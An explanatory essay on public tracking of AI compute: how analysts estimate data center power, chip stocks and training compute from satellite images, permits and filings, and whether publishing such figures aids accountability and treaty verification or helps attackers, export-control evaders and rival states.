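# Whether Public Tracking of AI Compute Helps Rivals or Intensifies Races

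## What is published about AI compute and what it shows

Public tracking of AI compute means using open sources to work out how much computing power AI developers have, where it is and what they have used it for, and publishing the findings openly online. Companies disclose some of this themselves. Academics, a nonprofit institute and several paid research firms piece together much of the rest from satellite images, building permits and financial filings. Supporters say tracking lets the public and governments check a powerful industry and makes agreements about AI possible. Opponents fear that it guides attackers, warns those who evade export controls, and pushes rivals to build faster or more carelessly. Much of the disagreement is about facts, beginning with what the published figures are and how far readers can trust them.

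### Chips, clusters and speeds

Compute means the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and the chips that supply it. Developers train a model by feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until its outputs improve. Running a model, also called inference, means using the finished model to answer questions. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor specialised for that. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. Google designs its own chip, the TPU, as do Amazon (Trainium) and Huawei (Ascend).

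The usual measure of a chip's speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations it can perform in a second. A chip processes shorter, less precise numbers faster, and AI developers have moved from numbers of 32 binary digits (bits) to 16 and lately to 8. Two accurate sources can therefore differ by a factor of two on the same chip's speed if they assume numbers of different lengths. Epoch AI, the nonprofit institute that keeps the largest free databases on the subject, mostly converts its figures to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match a given set of chips in 8-bit arithmetic. The H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 2 × 10^15 such operations a second. *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI's database of chip deliveries, counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s.

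A cluster is a large number of AI chips on one campus, linked so that they can work on one task. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "AI supercomputer" only for clusters that are at least 1% as fast as the world's fastest cluster when they start up. In March 2025 the fastest was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee. It had 200,000 chips and a combined speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic.

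Trackers publish three kinds of data about AI compute. Site data cover the location, layout, power supply and construction progress of a single data center, the building or campus that houses the chips. A compute stock is the total number of AI chips a company or country holds, or the combined speed of those chips. Training compute is the number of operations used to train one model. People conflate these measures in argument, although each comes from different evidence and is prone to different errors.

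### Estimating a single site

Owners choose what data to publish about their sites. Musk posts about his data centers on X, and the developer Crusoe included the power capacity and chip numbers of a site in Abilene, Texas, in its 2024 impact report. Cloud companies write promotional posts about their biggest machines but, as Pilz and colleagues observe, often stay vague about how many they have to avoid informing competitors. The oldest public list, the TOP500, has ranked supercomputers since 1993, but it includes only those whose owners run its test and submit the result. Cloud companies have little reason to do so, because the test takes an expensive machine away from paying work and measures 64-bit arithmetic, which modern AI hardly uses. Chinese owners stopped submitting in 2022. Firms such as SemiAnalysis and The Information sell their own databases to subscribers, usually without disclosing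 how they compile them.

Konstantin Pilz of Georgetown University and his coauthors tried to fill the gap by searching Google for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in successive twelve-day windows from 2019 to early 2025. They used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 web pages, which left about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. Combined with existing lists, this work produced a dataset of about 500 systems. The researchers withheld their Chinese sources.

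A search of published sources finds only what somebody has written about. In November 2025, Epoch AI opened a data center hub that starts from physical traces instead. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) contrasts it with Epoch AI's older database, which relied mainly on disclosures and press reports. The hub's *Methodology* describes the work in enough detail for an outsider to repeat much of it.

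The analysts get most of their leads on data center sites from news, company announcements, social media and commercial databases. They learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from the New York Times, for instance. Knowing only the county, they searched satellite images for freshly cleared land, found a group of buildings, and recognised the design from an Amazon site they had already identified in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they were looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, and came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site.

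Analysts can tell a data center from a warehouse in overhead images by the combination of cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators along its side, and a nearby electrical substation. Free, coarse images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are good enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were closed. To count cooling fans, analysts buy images in which one pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. They also read air-quality permit applications, which American owners normally have to file because diesel generators pollute. Local governments often post these applications online, sometimes with blueprints and the number of planned buildings. The generators' combined capacity helps analysts estimate a site's peak power, but it is becoming less reliable because the largest new sites increasingly install much less backup than they would need to run at full load.

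The step that matters most goes from fans to megawatts. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the equipment that carries the heat away has to roughly match the power that the chips draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team wants power first, because compute and cost follow from it, and often has little else to get it from. Using specifications for hundreds of cooling products, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model that predicts the capacity of one unit from its type, its fans and its floor space. Then:

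IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. To estimate it, the analysts divide cooling capacity by power usage effectiveness (PUE), because the coolers also remove heat from lighting and power supplies. PUE is the ratio of the whole facility's power draw to that of its computing equipment. The analysts assume a PUE of 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else, unless they have more specific information.

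For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, a model estimated 210.5 MW of cooling from a count of seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. A permit document put the water flow at 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

The product specifications would allow the cooling equipment's true capacity to be twice or half what the model predicts. Misidentifying the type of equipment causes larger errors. When the analysts treated the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin as evaporative towers, they got 1.5 GW, which is far too high for a building of that size. Where they had another figure for comparison, the model's output was between 77% and 118% of it, but they had tuned the model on those same figures, so this range makes the model look more accurate than it is. They estimate, more cautiously, that 80% of their IT power figures are within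 a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Epoch AI estimates chips and cost last, using each site's IT power. If the owner has not disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the company was buying about one quarter earlier, so a Microsoft building that opened by mid-2025 presumably holds Nvidia B200s. It then divides IT power by the power each chip draws, including the chip's share of the servers and network, to get the number of chips. To estimate cost, it multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt at every site, so the dollar figures add little information to the power figures.

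At one site, an outside estimate can be checked against the company's own figures. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* counts 121 chillers in a September 2025 picture of xAI's second Memphis data center, enough to support about 200 MW. The paid service SemiAnalysis also estimated 200 MW that autumn, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. SpaceX, which has since acquired xAI, later gave its own numbers in an S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public: about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the servers alone and, allowing for the remaining computing equipment, puts IT power at 239 MW. The estimate from the picture was therefore 16% too low if Epoch AI's reading is right, or 5% too low if the 210 MW covers all the computing equipment.

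### From watts to chips and back

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. Pilz and colleagues calculate a cluster's peak power as

Power = watts per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × 1.10

The factor 2.03 covers the other hardware (ordinary processors, network switches, storage) and comes from the specifications of an Nvidia server. The factor 1.10 covers cooling and losses in the building, and is the value used for AI data centers in 2025. An H100 draws up to 700 W. At that power, the 200,000 chips of Colossus would draw 140 MW, or 284 MW with the other hardware and about 313 MW with cooling and building losses included.

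Pilz and colleagues put Colossus at about 300 MW in March 2025, but this is probably not independent confirmation. When they convert the figure into American households, they start from 312 MW, which suggests that they calculated it with this formula and rounded it. Better evidence comes from the 15% of systems whose owners reported a power figure. Across machines with both a reported and a calculated value, the correlation is 0.97, but the machines vary so much in size that the correlation could be this high even if individual estimates were well off.

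An outsider usually has to estimate the number of chips from the site's power, using the formula in reverse. Each H100 accounts for 700 × 2.03 × 1.10, or about 1,563 W, so 300 MW implies about 192,000 chips. If the power estimate is off by a factor of two, the true number could be as low as 96,000 or as high as 384,000. With Epoch AI's factor of 1.4, the range narrows to between 137,000 and 269,000. That is precise enough to distinguish a very large site from a medium-sized one, but not to rank two very large sites of similar size.

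These estimates assume that the outsider has identified the right chip. Epoch AI interprets the SpaceX filing to mean that each GB200 processor at Colossus 2 needs about 2.2 kW, before the building's overhead. The same 300 MW would then supply only about 125,000 chips, but they would be as fast as about 317,000 H100s. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs, so a reader who mistakes whether "processor" means the superchip or a single GPU will double or halve the count.

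### What the maps cover

Both trackers initially covered a small share of the world's AI compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that their dataset captured 10–20% of all AI supercomputer capacity in early 2025. Coverage varied by company: the dataset included about 43% of Meta's chips, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of those at Amazon's cloud business and none of Apple's. It also included at least a fifth of all H100s but under 4% of Google's TPUs, which Google uses in-house and seldom publicises. Epoch AI's hub opened with 13 American sites and about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 15% of the AI compute that chip makers had delivered worldwide.

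The hub has grown fast since then. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the hub covered 44% of global AI compute across 86 sites in September 2026. On December 3, Epoch AI put coverage at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the world total is also an estimate.

The latest version of the hub covers 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. The largest is Colossus 2, at an estimated 1,246 MW and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. The New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon owns and the AI developer Anthropic uses, is second in power at 1,037 MW. A month earlier, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW, the figure Epoch had listed since the summer. The record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so any ranking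 should be cited with its date.

The hub misses some data centers that are hard to spot or poorly documented. Sites under 100 MW attract little notice, though their combined compute may be substantial. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Online permits are often scarce outside the United States. Federal Reserve staff (2026) charted Epoch AI's data on clusters and told readers to treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

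Units matter especially when comparing AI compute between countries. Epoch AI's entry *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a data center in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents of compute, based on satellite images, cooling towers, company disclosures and a local government announcement. That is 14% of the power of Colossus 2 but only 5.5% of its compute, because Huawei's chips do less computation per watt. Comparing the two sites by megawatts alone would overstate the Huawei site's relative compute by a factor of about 2.5.

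Even a good estimate of a data center's capacity doesn't show how the site is used. Average consumption is typically 60–80% of capacity. Companies often keep their rental contracts secret, so the user may be unknown even when the owner is known. One site can also serve many customers and run many jobs at once. Epoch AI groups buildings up to about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, so a site on its map is not always a cluster of machines that can train one model together. Estimated completion dates are even less certain, because they rely on permits and the pace of past construction, and builders change their plans.

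### Compute stocks

Estimates of how many AI chips the world has rest mostly on financial evidence. Nvidia reports its revenue, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales puts the part from computing products at $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI's analysts divide such revenue among chip types, partly by using executives' remarks on quarterly earnings calls, and then divide by estimated prices. The results depend heavily on those prices. An average of $30,000 a chip would imply 3.4 million chips for that year's revenue, while $25,000 would imply 4.1 million. Most of the 90% intervals in Epoch AI's chip sales data extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia estimates, because Nvidia has also disclosed shipments directly, and least confident in its Amazon estimates. Commercial research firms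 also publish their own figures, including Omdia, which tracks chip shipments, and IDC, which has estimated China's total.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Google owned the most. Epoch AI estimates each country's share from customs records and data on domestic production. Its *AI chips* puts the United States' share of the AI compute made since 2022 at 72% and China's at about 10%, including the chips that China makes itself.

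Compute is hardest to break down by user. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, while Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, gets only part of what Google owns. OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has disclosed its capacity over time in units of power: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Using limited disclosures like these and spending figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents (interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Google DeepMind had 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million). These estimates indicate that both had far more than SpaceXAI, at about 0.6 million, but the two intervals overlap too much to show whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind was ahead.

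Compute stocks do not show where the chips are located. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips by the owner's nationality, and American companies build data centers abroad. It counts chips on delivery to the vendor's immediate customer, which may be a server assembler, weeks or months before anyone switches them on. It leaves out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI estimates separately. The H100-equivalent also distorts the picture a little, because it measures raw arithmetic. Pilz and colleagues point out that the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale in China, has a seventh of the H100's computational power but runs some trained models about as well because it has fast memory. A Chinese stock in H100-equivalents may therefore understate how many users its owners can serve, even if it is a fair guide to what they can train.

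### Training compute

The compute used to train a model is measured in FLOP, the total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s measures a machine's speed. Epoch AI keeps the main public list, with figures on more than 3,200 systems going back to 1950. In mid-2026, the largest training run on the list was for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Pilz and colleagues calculate the cluster speed a training run needed by dividing its training compute by its length in seconds and then by 0.4, assuming that chips in training reach about 40% of their rated speed. The same relation gives the time a run would take on a given cluster. A run the size of Grok 4's, on a cluster as fast as Colossus was in March 2025, would take 5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 2 × 10^20) seconds, or about 72 days.

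The published data give little basis for predicting a company's next model from its newest data center. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned clusters were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required, so a big cluster showed its owner's capacity but not how the owner was using it. Pilz and colleagues found a plausible cluster for only about half of the largest known runs, and official confirmation of the match for a third.

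Published figures also understate the compute used to develop a model. They cover the training run that produced it, but laboratories use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such work rather than final training runs. A rival that budgeted only for the published figure would have much less compute than the original developer used.

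The risks and benefits of publication depend on the kind of data. Someone planning to damage a data center needs its address and would benefit from knowing where its substation is. Site data can provide both, but Google's share of the world's chips provides neither. A competitor deciding how many chips to order would find company totals and completion dates more useful than aerial photographs. A government trying to hold another country to a limit on AI chips would need national totals and a way to check them against actual buildings. For a firm with smuggled hardware, the risk is an entry that links it to a particular building. Training compute figures describe existing models, so they reveal the least about physical targets and the most about how much effort a given ability took. The decision to publish or withhold site layouts therefore needs a separate justification from the decision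 to publish or withhold national totals.

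## The case for publishing

Supporters of open tracking make four arguments, which call for different data. Residents, grid planners and regulators want site data so that they can hold developers to account. Governments and voters want figures on compute stocks and training compute, because private companies now own most of the machines that AI depends on. Analysts want site data to check companies' claims. States that wished to limit AI compute would need national totals that all of them accepted, and a way to verify those totals on site.

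### What local people are not told

Developers planning data centers often ask local officials, and sometimes landowners, to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid them to share what they learn. Many developers also apply through shell companies, whose names hide the real owner. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025), an NBC News article, reviewed more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In most, local officials had signed NDAs and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies. The sociologist Eric Bonds found NDAs in 25 of 31 Virginia localities with existing or proposed data centers, and thinks the true number is higher because some agreements may not count as public records.

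When data center plans are kept secret, residents mainly lose time. In Pine Island, Minnesota, talks about a large data center began in late 2023. A resident quoted in the Minnesota Legislature's *Nondisclosure agreements could become no-nos for municipalities* said the public found out in September 2025, four months before the city approved it. In Mason County, Kentucky, a resident and NBC News both requested records of a proposed project and received none, because state law exempts records of a business's search for a site from disclosure. Yet a local power cooperative's records showed that a new customer had asked for grid upgrades to serve a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031. That is more power than any data center on Epoch AI's map can draw today.

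The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, proposes in its policy guide *Transparency* that every data center applicant disclose projected water and electricity use, noise, emissions, tax breaks, jobs and the names of all the companies involved. Operators would then report their water and electricity use every month, and state and federal websites would publish the figures. Noël, writing for the consumer group Public Citizen in *The Secret Data Center Buildout*, asks for much the same information, plus the size and number of planned data centers.

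National totals are a poor substitute for reports from individual facilities. American data centers consumed an estimated 228 billion gallons of water in 2023, about 8% of what Americans put on their lawns, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Water and the AI Infrastructure Boom*. But a site that uses a modest amount by national standards can do serious harm if it draws on a stressed aquifer, so the article calls for mandatory reporting by every facility. The fund, a think tank, takes no position of its own. Grid planners also need to know where new demand will appear. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* quotes a forecast that data centers will use 9–17% of American electricity by 2030, up from 4–5%.

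Developers have reasons for secrecy. In *Nondisclosure Agreements Are Routine. Why Are They Controversial for Data Centers?* (Saxena, 2026), an industry consultant said that developers approach towns while they are still comparing sites, and don't want to reveal which properties they are considering, who might rent the building or how they would pay for it. In Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), the head of the developer Applied Digital said that a listed company's plan for a new campus can move its share price, and that a nondisclosure agreement keeps officials who know about the plan from accidentally breaking insider trading rules. Louisiana's economic development secretary added that companies tell officials more once the officials have signed.

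The reasons for NDAs are strongest before a developer has chosen a site, but some NDAs last for years after the proposal. Not every developer insists on one. West Feliciana Parish in Louisiana attracted a $10 billion data center without NDAs and posted the water and power agreements, the land appraisals and the signed deal on its website. Michigan Public found that residents there still worried about water and noise, but they could at least look up the tax incentives.

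Some of the largest builders have started to give up NDAs with local governments. Microsoft announced in *Putting communities first* in March 2026 that it would stop using them, and Amazon followed in October and OpenAI in November. The pledges don't always cover partners and contractors. Saxena notes that an OpenAI project in Wisconsin is still covered by two confidentiality agreements that its partners signed with a state agency.

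Legislators have moved more slowly. They introduced bills against such NDAs in more than a dozen states, but by late August only Delaware's had cleared a legislature (Miller, *US lawmakers push for AI data center transparency with limited success*, 2026). Delaware's bill applies to data centers of 100 MW or more (Delaware General Assembly, *Senate Bill 312*, 2026), and *DE SB312* (LegiScan, 2026) records votes of 20–0 and 37–3. In October the New Jersey Senate passed a bill that would bar local authorities from approving any project whose developer had used an NDA to hide its plans (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals*, 2026).

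A person can support all these bills and reasonably see no need to publish how many chips Google owns. Neither AI Now nor Public Citizen asks for chip counts, and residents would learn little about water use from them, because two sites with similar computing capacity can need very different amounts of water depending on their climate and cooling. The local campaign justifies publishing where a data center will stand, who is behind it and how much water and power it will use. It doesn't justify publishing detailed building layouts, and it has no bearing on whether to publish chip counts.

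### Figures that used to be in public hands

The case for publishing compute stocks starts with a shift in ownership toward companies. In 2019 the US Department of Energy owned the world's leading AI supercomputer, Summit. Pilz and colleagues estimate that companies owned 40% of AI supercomputer capacity that year and 80% in 2025. The leading company machines became 2.7 times as fast each year and the leading public ones 1.9 times, a difference that compounds to a factor of about eight over six years. The company-owned Colossus cost about $7 billion, while the most expensive government machines cost $600 million each. The exact ownership split is uncertain because the dataset covers only a small part of the world's capacity. Companies also disclose less than public laboratories do, so their true share may be higher than 80%.

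When governments owned the leading machines, they knew what those machines could do. Pilz and colleagues argue that governments now increasingly lack data on the AI infrastructure in their own countries, and so struggle to follow the technology's progress or plan a coherent strategy. University researchers are also losing firsthand knowledge of the technology, as the share of large-scale machine learning models they produced fell from about 65% in 2012 to 10% in 2023.

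Epoch AI gave a similar reason for opening its data center hub, saying that the true capacity of the largest sites had remained "opaque". It intended the hub for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. National debates about AI depend on how much compute the leading companies have, how fast it is growing and how much of it is abroad. Informing them requires figures on compute stocks, and on training compute when people want to know how much effort a new ability took. Voters have little use for site details such as the position of a cooling tower.

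In October 2026 the University of Virginia's National Security Institute opened a public tracker of American data centers. *New U.S. Data Center Ecosystem Tracker Brings AI Infrastructure Into View* (Cole, 2026) presents it as a contribution to competition with China, arguing that American leadership in AI depends on physical infrastructure and that the constraints on building more of it are hard to see. One of the tracker's three maps shows individual facilities with their status, capacity, power, water and local opposition. Another groups them into hexagons 50 km across, and the third compares Virginia's 133 counties and independent cities. The institute invites feedback from researchers and community organizers, and plans to compare American and Chinese capabilities later.

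The institute treats US rivalry with China as a reason to publish, apparently because unforeseen shortages of power, water and land could slow American construction. People who want to withhold compute data often cite the same rivalry. The institute's announcement doesn't discuss what China might learn from the maps.

### Testing what companies say

Companies have reason to exaggerate how much they are building, because an impressive programme can attract investors, customers and staff. Outsiders can't inspect the sites to count the chips. In January 2026 Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt-scale cluster for training AI and would reach 1.5 GW by April, according to Komersant's *Musk's company is the first in the world*. Researchers at Epoch AI then published a satellite image that showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus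 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. That is about a third of the cooling a site needs to run a gigawatt of chips for long.

Epoch AI now puts the site's IT power at 239 MW in mid-January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW in June. Musk may have meant the power of the whole facility, not only the computing equipment, but Epoch AI says a facility typically draws about 1.3 times its IT power, which would raise 239 MW to only about 311 MW. SpaceX's later share filing also fits the lower figures. It listed a first cluster of about 210 MW, a second of 220 MW and a further expansion of more than 400 MW, about 830 MW in all. Epoch AI used the filing to refine its dated estimates, so their agreement with it is weak evidence, but the 350 MW estimate predates the filing.

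This is the clearest documented case of a public tracker correcting a company's claim. We don't know whether any investor, customer or regulator acted on the correction.

The Federation of American Scientists ran a similar check on a 100 MW data center that the developer Khazna was building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free satellite image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025 the company reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the metal framing appears close to completion only in August. The Federation acknowledges that the company may have meant something else by "steel structures".

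Khazna had also promised to have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 the company itself moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, and the federation published its comparison only after the events. The images gave outsiders a reason to discount Khazna's next announcement, but there is no sign that they changed what the company did.

A better candidate for a decision changed by publication is xAI's removal of gas turbines from its first Colossus site in Memphis. According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs from March 2025 showed 35. Residents complained, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and an image from that October shows 12. The photographs exposed the extra turbines, but they may not be why xAI removed them. Cleanview, a company that tracks energy projects, links the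 removal to new substations, which gave the site grid power and made temporary turbines less necessary. Both explanations may be partly true. The March photographs also came from a flight commissioned for this purpose, not from a standing public tracker.

In Tucson, Arizona, residents built their own dashboard for Project Blue, a $3.6 billion Amazon proposal that officials had discussed under an NDA. They calculated that the project would use more energy than all the city's homes combined, and the city council later rejected it. Kainz attributes the vote to a wider public outcry after a leak exposed the project, and says secrecy made the outcry worse. The dashboard may have helped, but nobody can say how much. There is no known case of a public tracker of AI compute clearly changing a government's or company's decision by itself.

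### A shared count for agreements

Any agreement to limit AI compute would need data on compute stocks to set the limit and data on individual sites to check it. If two countries accepted equal limits but each suspected the other of owning twice the chips it declared, neither would trust the limits, and both would have a reason to break them first. Pilz and colleagues suggest that intelligence on other countries' compute could make future agreements easier to verify. The Federation of American Scientists recommends satellite imagery as one way to do this, and points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes and has its own team of imagery analysts.

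Very large data centers suit this kind of monitoring because they are hard to hide and slow to build. When Epoch AI opened its hub, it found that the sites it tracked would take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. A country that bought a new image every few months would probably notice such a site well before it was finished, if it knew where to look.

Analysts need to know where to look before they can track data centers by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists warns that even very large data centers may look too ordinary to find without a lead, and that smaller ones can sit inside existing buildings. Clouds can hide a site, and ordinary satellite cameras can't see the chips inside. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that images reveal little about the number and type of chips at a site or how much power they use. The federation replies that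 images can still confirm construction progress and give a broad estimate of capacity.

Such estimates depend on other sources, as the Colossus site in Memphis shows. The local utility had said that one planned substation there would supply 150 MW. An analyst could see another of about the same size in an image and infer that it would also supply 150 MW, which matched the utility's later plans. The image alone would have shown only that the two substations were similar in size.

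Even a good estimate leaves room for cheating. If inspectors' estimates had Epoch AI's margin of error, a factor of 1.4, a site estimated at 1 GW could be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.4 GW. Under a treaty that limited each site to 1 GW, inspectors could be reasonably confident of a breach only when their estimate passed 1.4 GW. The cap would also have to allow for chip type, because Huawei's chips do much less computing per watt.

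Today's maps are better at proving a breach than compliance. A country whose known sites exceed its compute limit has broken it, even if analysts have missed other sites. But when the known sites fall below the limit, the missing ones could still put the country over it, and even Epoch AI's hub misses a large part of the world's AI compute. Records of chip production and sales could help account for the missing compute, since a country that had received far more chips than its known sites could hold would have to explain where the rest were.

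The nuclear example supports using satellite imagery, but an inspection agency can use images without publishing them. If a count is public, a government can cite it to a rival or its own legislature without revealing what its spy satellites can see. Smaller countries without such satellites can use it too. They would still need enough detail to check the count, and a site's owner may consider that detail a security risk.

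### Whether governments could collect the figures privately

Pilz and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report the performance of their largest machines and the total extent of their infrastructure, but the proposal doesn't require these reports to be published. A confidential report could be much more accurate than a public estimate, because a company knows how many chips it has, while an outsider has to infer the number from cooling fans. Such a report might well be enough for planning a national strategy or a power grid.

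It would do less for residents. In most NDA disputes, some part of the government already had information that the public lacked. In Arizona, Pima County had signed the NDA for Project Blue, and even the leaders of Tucson, whose utilities would have supplied the water and power, learned the details only late in the process. The county has since decided that its NDAs must end 90 days before any vote.

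The European Union has more formal reporting rules for data centers than the United States, but legislation from 2024 makes all information about individual facilities confidential, on the ground that disclosure would harm competitiveness. According to the German Marshall Fund article, several legal experts think this violates the Aarhus Convention, an international agreement on the public's environmental rights. Officials may be able to use the confidential data for planning, but a town considering a new data center can't use it to see how much water a similar one consumes.

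The US government could not easily collect these figures, because federal agencies face legal and procedural limits on demanding new data from companies, and responsibility for water is split among federal, state and local bodies and the utilities. Public trackers can start without new legal powers because they work from permits, photographs and company statements. They also let people outside government check what officials say. If a minister claimed that a rival country was about to overtake their own in AI compute, voters could not check the claim if only the government held the figures.

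## The case for withholding

The case for publishing less about AI compute applies even to accurate figures, and gets stronger as trackers improve. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Bostrom catalogued such risks rather than weighing them, and thought that in many cases people should ignore the hazard, because the benefits of information can far outweigh its harms. A critic of tracking therefore has to explain who would use the data and for what, not just show that a hazard exists.

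### How true information does harm

Bostrom sorts information hazards partly by how the information travels. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal germ. The location of the substation that powers a data center campus could be such a detail. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough to be dangerous, because a capable reader can work out the details. Disclosing training compute can create this kind of hazard. Someone who learns that a laboratory reached a new ability mainly by using ten times as much compute knows roughly how to repeat it, even without seeing any code.

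An attention hazard is the risk created by pointing out facts that are already public. An adversary has many ways to do harm and must search for the most potent, so anyone who singles those out does part of the search. A list of the largest AI data centers, ranked by power, can help an adversary in this way even if local newspapers have already published every address on it.

A signalling hazard comes from what a message reveals about its sender. Musk's overstated gigawatt announcement still gave rivals an idea of xAI's ambitions. A government agency that published an exact chip count for a foreign site would reveal how much its satellites or informants could see. A nonprofit that works from permits and purchased images mostly avoids this hazard, because its figures carry no message from the site's owner.

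Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression of information often backfires, since an adversary who notices it may conclude that the information is valuable. If a tracker deleted one data center at a government's request, anyone with an earlier copy could identify it. Withholding a whole kind of data from the start, such as all building layouts, is safer than removing single entries later.

### Four routes from publication to harm

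An attacker could use site data to choose a target. Suppose a hostile group wants to disrupt an AI developer but doesn't know which buildings the developer depends on. A public tracker lists sites with their size, likely user and stage of construction. The group could pick the site whose loss would hurt the developer most and use the tracker's images to plan its attack.

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank report that draws on 21 experts, calls AI data centers likely targets for China and Russia, which may want to steal intellectual property or sabotage systems that support armies and industry. Good site data would make some of the methods it describes easier, such as picking up electromagnetic emissions from the hardware, which requires knowing where the hardware is, or tampering with cooling or power equipment before installation, which requires knowing what a site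 will buy and when. The report's four recommendations cover security standards, research, the sharing of information about incidents, and parts made in China, but not hiding where data centers are.

Naming the companies inside a building could also help spies. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, warn about colocation, in which several companies rent space for their servers in one facility. A Chinese tenant or a maintenance contractor could plant a device or swap a component inches from an American developer's machines. Colocation sites hold roughly a fifth of the world's computing capacity, and their landlords rarely advertise who the tenants are. A tracker that named tenants would show spies where to rent space. It would also help American developers find out who their neighbours are, which Shah and Feldman think they should at least know.

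Data centers in the Gulf have already come under attack, so the danger is real. People disagree about how much a free map adds to what attackers already know.

People evading export controls benefit most from learning how investigators work. Suppose a company fills a building with smuggled Nvidia chips, and a tracker publishes the site along with its evidence, such as a count of cooling towers and a local government announcement. The company now knows which evidence exposed it, and next time it can cover the cooling equipment, spread the chips across several buildings too small to attract notice, or ask officials to keep quiet. Other smugglers can read the entry and do the same. Government investigators who relied on such evidence then lose it too, and may never find out how much they have missed.

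The objection in this case is that a public entry alerts the smuggler as well as the authorities, while a private tip would reach only the authorities. Exposing the smuggler is not itself the harm. Bostrom gives the example of a criminal whose whereabouts the police discover, which is a hazard for the criminal, though the arrest can be a good thing. Even if entries were withheld, evaders would still have some information, because Epoch AI's published methodology already explains how its analysts interpret cooling equipment.

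A rival state would be more interested in national totals. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a report on what Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about "China's compute gap". A Chinese official could cite the roughly sevenfold American lead in Epoch AI's totals to argue for bigger subsidies and faster construction. American officials might then see the new construction and decide they must build faster too.

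Figures that showed the gap closing could also lead American developers to cut their safety tests short to stay ahead. In at least one formal model of a race, teams take more risks once they know one another's positions. Press coverage can add to the pressure by presenting the numbers as a contest, as GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) did with Epoch AI's hub.

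Bostrom describes a similar problem in military research. Secrets leak, perhaps faster as the leader's advantage grows, so a leader that moves quickly may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner. It might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. To do that, it must know how far behind its rival is, and public compute totals are one way to find out. Publishing those totals could lead the trailing country to speed up, but it could also allow the leading one to slow down.

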